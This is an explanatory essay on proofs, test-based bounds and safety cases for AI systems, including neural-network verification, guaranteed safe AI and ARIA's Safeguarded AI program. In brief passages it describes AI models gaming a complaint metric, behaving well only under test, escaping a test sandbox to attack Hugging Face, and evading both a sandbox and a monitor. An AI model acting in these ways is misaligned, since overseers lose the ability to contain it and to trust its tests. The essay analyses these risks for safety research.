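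Checking a finished proof usually takes far less work than finding one. Schmidhuber's design needs almost no separate checking, because the proof searcher can change a proof only through six instructions, none of which can add an invalid step.

Checking a proof takes little computation, so the checker doesn't have to repeat the builder's search, understand the successor, or become more powerful whenever the builder does. A checker that people wrote for a weak system can still check the proofs of one a thousand times faster, as long as the proofs don't become too long, so the questioner's worry was unfounded in this respect.

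Someone must find both the improvement and its proof before the proof can be checked. Suppose it takes 100 hours to find an improvement, 1,000 hours to find a proof and one hour to check it. Making the check instantaneous would save less than 0.1 percent of the total time, while skipping the proof would save about 90 percent. A developer in a hurry therefore has a strong reason to replace the proof with tests, even though this gives up the guarantee.

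## Guarantees for learned systems that are not perfect

It is possible to prove useful things about an imperfect system. Suppose a neural network sets the doses for an insulin pump and sometimes gets them wrong. The manufacturer adds one line of ordinary code that replaces any dose above 10 units with 10. A short proof can then show that the software never orders more than 10 units at a time, however bad the network is. Someone can check this proof without understanding the network or diabetes.

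The guarantee covers only that property. Ten units may still be far too much for a particular patient, and the pump may deliver nothing when the patient needs insulin.

### Four kinds of guarantee

People can make claims of very different strength about the same pump. The table starts with the strongest.

| Kind of guarantee | Example |
|---|---|
| Proof for all inputs | No blood sugar reading can make the software order more than 10 units |
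| Proof for a bounded set of inputs | For every reading in the normal range, the network chooses less than 3 units |
| Probabilistic bound | With 95 percent confidence, the network's dose is badly wrong in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases like those tested |
| Test result | The network's dose was never badly wrong in 3,000 recorded cases |

A stronger guarantee can be less useful if it covers a less important property. Patients care much more about getting the right dose than about whether some reading could produce an order for 11 units, but nobody has a formula for the right dose that a proof could use.

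*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses a finer scale with eleven levels, from no quantitative guarantee to a proof short enough for people to read. The levels in between include standard sets of tests, automated searches for inputs that cause failures, and proven upper limits on the probability of failure.

### How many tests a bound requires

If a system fails each test with probability *p*, and the tests are independent, it passes all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To get a 95 percent upper bound on *p* after *n* tests without a failure, we find the value of *p* that would make such a clean record only 5 percent likely:

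(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

For small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So *np* is about 3 and the bound is about 3/*n*. For the pump, 3,000 cases without a bad dose give a bound of 1 in 1,000. Lowering the bound to 1 in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester would need about 4.7 million tests for the same bound.

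Dalrymple and colleagues consider a self-driving car that travels a million miles without its test driver intervening, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The record is rather weak evidence for this, because a car that needed help once every million miles on average would still have a 37 percent chance of achieving it. Three million miles without an intervention would be much better evidence.

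The tests also have to come from the conditions in which people will use the system. Three million tests of the pump on adults wouldn't give a bound for children, and testing the same 3,000 patients a thousand times each wouldn't count as three million independent tests. Conditions can also change after the tests. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people might drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

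The bound means very little if somebody is trying to make the system fail. Random tests will almost never find a fault that affects one input in a trillion, but an attacker who looks for it may find it. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system that can recognize a test might also behave well only during tests.

### Proving a property of a neural network

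A proof can cover every input in a bounded set, including inputs nobody has tested. Suppose one unit in a network computes 2*x* − *y*, where *x* is between 0.9 and 1.1 and *y* is between 0.4 and 0.6. The output is smallest when *x* is smallest and *y* is largest, which gives 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2. It is largest when *x* is largest and *y* is smallest, which gives 2 × 1.1 − 0.4 = 1.8. These two calculations prove that the output lies between 1.2 and 1.8 for all of the infinitely many possible inputs in these ranges.

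A verifier can do this for every unit in the first layer, use the results as the input ranges for the second layer, and continue to the end of the network. Many networks also replace negative numbers with zero between layers. This is easy to include, since a range from −1 to 2 becomes a range from 0 to 2.

But the ranges usually get looser with each layer. Let *a* be the output of the unit above, and let a neighboring unit compute *b* = 2*x* + *y*, which lies between 2.2 and 2.8. Suppose a unit in the next layer computes *b* − *a*. A verifier that uses only the two ranges calculates that *b* − *a* lies between 2.2 − 1.8 = 0.4 and 2.8 − 1.2 = 1.6. But *b* − *a* equals 2*y*, so it actually lies between 0.8 and 1.2.

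The calculated range is three times too wide because it allows *b* to be at its smallest while *a* is at its largest. This can't happen, since the smallest *b* requires *x* to be 0.9 and the largest *a* requires it to be 1.1. If every layer tripled the width in this way, the range after ten layers would be 59,049 times too wide.

Such a range is sound but may not prove anything useful. Suppose engineers need *b* − *a* to stay above 0.5. It always does, but a calculated minimum of 0.4 doesn't establish this. Dividing the range of inputs can help. If *x* is between 0.9 and 1.0, *a* is at most 1.6 and *b* is at least 2.2. If *x* is between 1.0 and 1.1, *a* is at most 1.8 and *b* is at least 2.4. In both cases *b* − *a* is at least 0.6, which proves the property. This method becomes impractical with many inputs. Even a small image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and halving the range of each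 would produce about 10<sup>236</sup> pieces.

A verifier can also keep the formulas for *a* and *b* instead of only their ranges, then subtract one from the other to get exactly 2*y*. This is harder when the network replaces negative numbers with zero, because a unit whose input might be negative or positive doesn't follow a single formula. The verifier has to either enclose the unit's output between two straight lines, which makes the range looser again, or consider the negative and positive cases separately. With 1,000 such units, there are up to 2<sup>1000</sup> combinations of cases.

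### What verifiers can handle

Researchers compare these methods in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 sets of problems. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. In a typical problem, the tool has to prove that a classifier gives the same answer for every image within a small distance ε of a given one, or find an image for which it doesn't.

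A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if it would be right more than 15 times in 16. The organizers usually don't know the answers in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce an input that causes it. A false proof can therefore still earn points if no other tool finds a counterexample.

The networks vary enormously in size. Those in the ACAS Xu benchmark, which advise pilots on avoiding collisions, have only five inputs and 300 hidden units each. Researchers have checked, for example, whether a network ever reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, across a range of speeds and distances. VGG-16, an image classifier, is at the other extreme, with about 138 million parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts. Its problems concern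 changes to the pixels of particular images. A proof that the network still labels one photograph of a pretzel "pretzel" after small changes doesn't show that it recognizes pretzels in general.

Some language models have about a trillion parameters, and it is much harder to say what we would want to prove about them. Kaulen and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem. One of the competing tools, NNV, includes a method that scales better to large networks but gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

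Understanding how a network works can make a proof about it shorter. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tried this on tiny transformers, the type of network used in language models, which they had trained to pick the largest number in a short list. There are about 16.8 million possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, so a computer can find a network's exact accuracy by trying them all. Gross and colleagues instead used their understanding of the network's internal workings to prove a minimum accuracy with much less computation.

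This guarantee allows the network to make mistakes but limits how many. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that a more accurate understanding of the network led to tighter bounds. But small errors with no obvious pattern added up in the shorter proofs, much as the ranges do in a deep network. That may be a serious problem for larger, less orderly networks.

### World model, specification and verifier

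A proof about a network's outputs often isn't enough, because people care about what those outputs cause. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore proposed a family of methods they call guaranteed safe AI, which has three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain;
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects;
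- a *verifier*, which produces a proof or a bound on the probability that the system violates the specification, assuming the world model is right.

Suppose a learned program steers a warehouse robot at up to 2 meters per second. The specification requires the robot to have stopped before it touches anyone. In the world model, the robot's brakes slow it by 4 meters per second every second, and people move at no more than 2 meters per second. The robot therefore needs at most half a second and half a meter to stop, and in that time a person can come 1 meter closer. A simple controller that brakes whenever someone is within 1.5 meters satisfies the specification, provided that its sensors work and it reacts instantly. The learned program can choose any route, because the controller overrides it when someone is that close.

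This proof covers every path a person could take at up to 2 meters per second, so it doesn't need to predict where anyone will walk. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behavior that is both accurate and understandable, so they suggest modeling the range of things people might do. The disadvantage is that the robot will often stop for people who weren't going to come near it.

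The proof also doesn't cover somebody running at 4 meters per second, because the robot would need to start braking 2.5 meters away. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitors that check whether the model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system that follows a simpler, more limited specification when they don't.

### The case for requiring proof

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro want to apply proof much more widely. They argue that proofs are the best way to control an AI smarter than its overseers, because even the smartest system can't prove a falsehood, and a simple program can check its proofs with little computation.

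Tegmark and Omohundro would replace most deployed neural networks with proof-carrying code and build hardware that won't run anything without a proof of its safety. In one of their scenarios, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make its DNA, and release it from drones. Under their proposal, every machine in this chain would need a proof before acting, so neither the DNA synthesizer nor the drones would operate.

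They call this the only path to guaranteed control. Part of their argument uses Gödel's completeness theorem, by which anything true in all models of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that, because computers have a finite number of states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI might find.

This is correct in principle for a finite machine, since one could examine every state. But real machines have far too many states to examine, and even if a proof exists, it might be too long to write down. So engineers can't conclude that a machine has a flaw just because they haven't found a proof. And if there is a flaw, an attacker may not find it. People rely on encryption methods that nobody has proved unbreakable, because decades of attempts to break them have failed. I think Tegmark and Omohundro are right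 that only a proof can give mathematical certainty, but a system without one may still be safe enough.

A proof can also be correct and give no protection. Tegmark and Omohundro think it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They also mention that for 15 years, the code meant to prevent an unauthorized launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. A system with that code could meet their specification.

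### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

The DNA synthesizer is an example of what critics doubt, because proving that a new sequence is harmless would require a model of what it does inside a human body. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that proofs are about symbols rather than the world, and that the threats people worry about most involve systems too complex to model in the necessary detail. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this. They note that even perfect physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that people can learn only by observation.

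They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose we have proved that a plan of *n* steps is safe according to the model, and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. The plan is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. For 1,000 steps and an ε of 1 in 10,000, this bound is about 90 percent. If ε is 1 in 100, the bound is less than 0.01 percent, so the proof guarantees almost nothing. Somebody also has to justify the value of ε, which may be as hard as building the model.

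Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that this would require the world to be predictable enough to model. This reply seems weaker to me, because an AI could cause a disaster with a good model of one small part of the world, while a proof of safety would have to cover everything the AI might do.

The best defense of these guarantees is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. If the model assumes that people move at no more than 2 meters per second, an engineer can object that some people run faster. Nobody can inspect an assumption that exists only in a network's training data. But an explicit assumption can still be false, and a formal proof may persuade people to trust it too much.

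Agents might learn better models than people can write by hand. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes research on agents that learn a predictive model of their surroundings while building a simpler, symbolic version of it that a verifier can analyze. The proposal draws on separate results in which researchers measured the error such simplifications introduce and guaranteed that an agent's behavior would improve safely. Nobody has yet shown that the combination works outside limited settings.

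### Whether anyone can specify harm

Even with a perfect model of the world, we would still have to decide which outcomes count as harm. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether recommending jogging is harmful depends on the person's heart, the weather and the traffic. We could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* is harmful, but then we would need a reliable way to find out what it believes.

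A measurable substitute can fail once a system optimizes it. If the specification limits the number of complaints, the chatbot could meet it by making complaints hard to submit. The specification could instead be learned from people's choices, but different sets of preferences can explain the same choices, even with unlimited data. Someone who always takes the slow train might want to save money or might enjoy the view.

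Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most approaches to AI safety also require someone to define what a system should aim for. That is fair, but a vague goal does more damage in a proof than in a test. Someone reviewing a chatbot's answers can notice an unexpected kind of harm, while a proof checker accepts anything the specification allows.

The definition can be easier to write if it covers the whole system instead of one component. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, but engineers can define a collision. Some useful properties don't require a definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain known pathogens, and AI chips that stop working after a fixed date or outside a permitted area. Blocking known pathogens wouldn't stop someone from making a new one, but it would make an attack harder.

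The most practical response to both objections may therefore be to prove narrow properties of the software and hardware *around* an AI. A proof that an AI can't read files outside its own folder requires a model of the computer, but not a theory of human values or a prediction of what the AI will try. The model of the computer is part of the trusted base, and the record of verified software suggests that most remaining faults would be there or in the unverified code.

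### What funders now support

The best-known funded program in this field has moved in that direction. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started Safeguarded AI in 2024 under David Dalrymple. ARIA originally hoped to show that powerful AI could do valuable work, such as balancing an electricity grid, through a "gatekeeper" that allowed only actions with mathematical guarantees. It also hoped this would help build international agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through such gatekeepers.

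In November 2025, ARIA canceled an £18 million award for a team to develop the necessary machine learning. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that AI had advanced faster than he expected and that he now thought many of these abilities would soon arrive anyway. A dedicated team therefore seemed much less valuable to him than when the program began. He had also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would choose none of the applicants.

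Nora Ammann has since taken over as director. She writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the program's revised plan of May 2026, that the £18 million went instead to software tools that large numbers of AI agents can use to write and check proofs. She also thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The program dropped a planned funding round for physical applications, though existing projects of that kind continue.

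According to its website, ARIA's Safeguarded AI program has a total budget of £59 million. The site lists eight new cybersecurity projects worth £22 million, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The program is due to end in late 2027, which leaves little time to find out whether verified systems of this size will work reliably in ordinary use. Separately, Tegmark reports that his group is working on a formally verified version of the messaging app Signal.

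ARIA said it made the change because of the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics, not because of doubts about modeling the world. But those doubts matter less in cybersecurity. People designed the computers and wrote the software, so they have much better models of them than of a human body or an economy.

The program's goal is still to prove properties of learned systems, partly by using certificates. Suppose a neural network keeps a drone at a fixed point. A certificate could be a formula whose value is zero at that point, is positive everywhere else, and falls by at least 1 percent with every step the network takes. If such a formula exists, the drone must keep getting closer to the point by that measure and can't drift away. Mathematicians call this kind of formula a Lyapunov function.

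Ammann expects AI to do the difficult work of finding such formulas, including ones that are themselves neural networks. The checker only has to confirm that the number falls after one step from any starting position, so it doesn't need to simulate whole flights. The methods from the verification competition can help with this check. α,β-CROWN won in 2025, and its developers say their latest technique more than halved the time for problems of this kind.

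### Safety cases

AI companies mostly make a different kind of argument, called a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI companies. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for developers to explain why an advanced system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

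OpenAI took up safety cases after July 2026, when its agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In September it called them "an aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of AI ability brings new complexity. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before release.

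A safety case divides a broad claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For example, a company might argue that a model in training can't do serious damage because a sandbox keeps it off the internet and a monitor catches harmful actions. Suppose the sandbox fails once in 1,000 attempts and the monitor misses one harmful action in 100. If these failures are independent, a harmful action gets past both only once in 100,000 attempts. But if whatever helps the model escape also hides it from the monitor, the rate could be as high as once in 1,000.

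The evidence can include proofs. A proof about the sandbox's software could replace the figure of one in 1,000 with a much smaller one, as long as the hardware behaves as the proof assumes. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves call for safety cases with quantitative guarantees, based on experiments, theory or both. A safety case can also cover things that nobody knows how to specify, such as whether a model is honest. But no program can check the whole argument the way a proof checker checks a proof. People have to judge whether the smaller claims support the broad one, and many of the people who judge this for OpenAI's models work for OpenAI, which wants to release them.

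Much of the current evidence comes from tests. OpenAI has its strongest models try to break out of its training systems and reach the internet. If the models make 3,000 independent attempts and all fail, the rule of 3/*n* gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the chance that an attempt succeeds. This bound applies only to the models that were tested, but the training systems are meant to contain the next model, which may be better at escaping.
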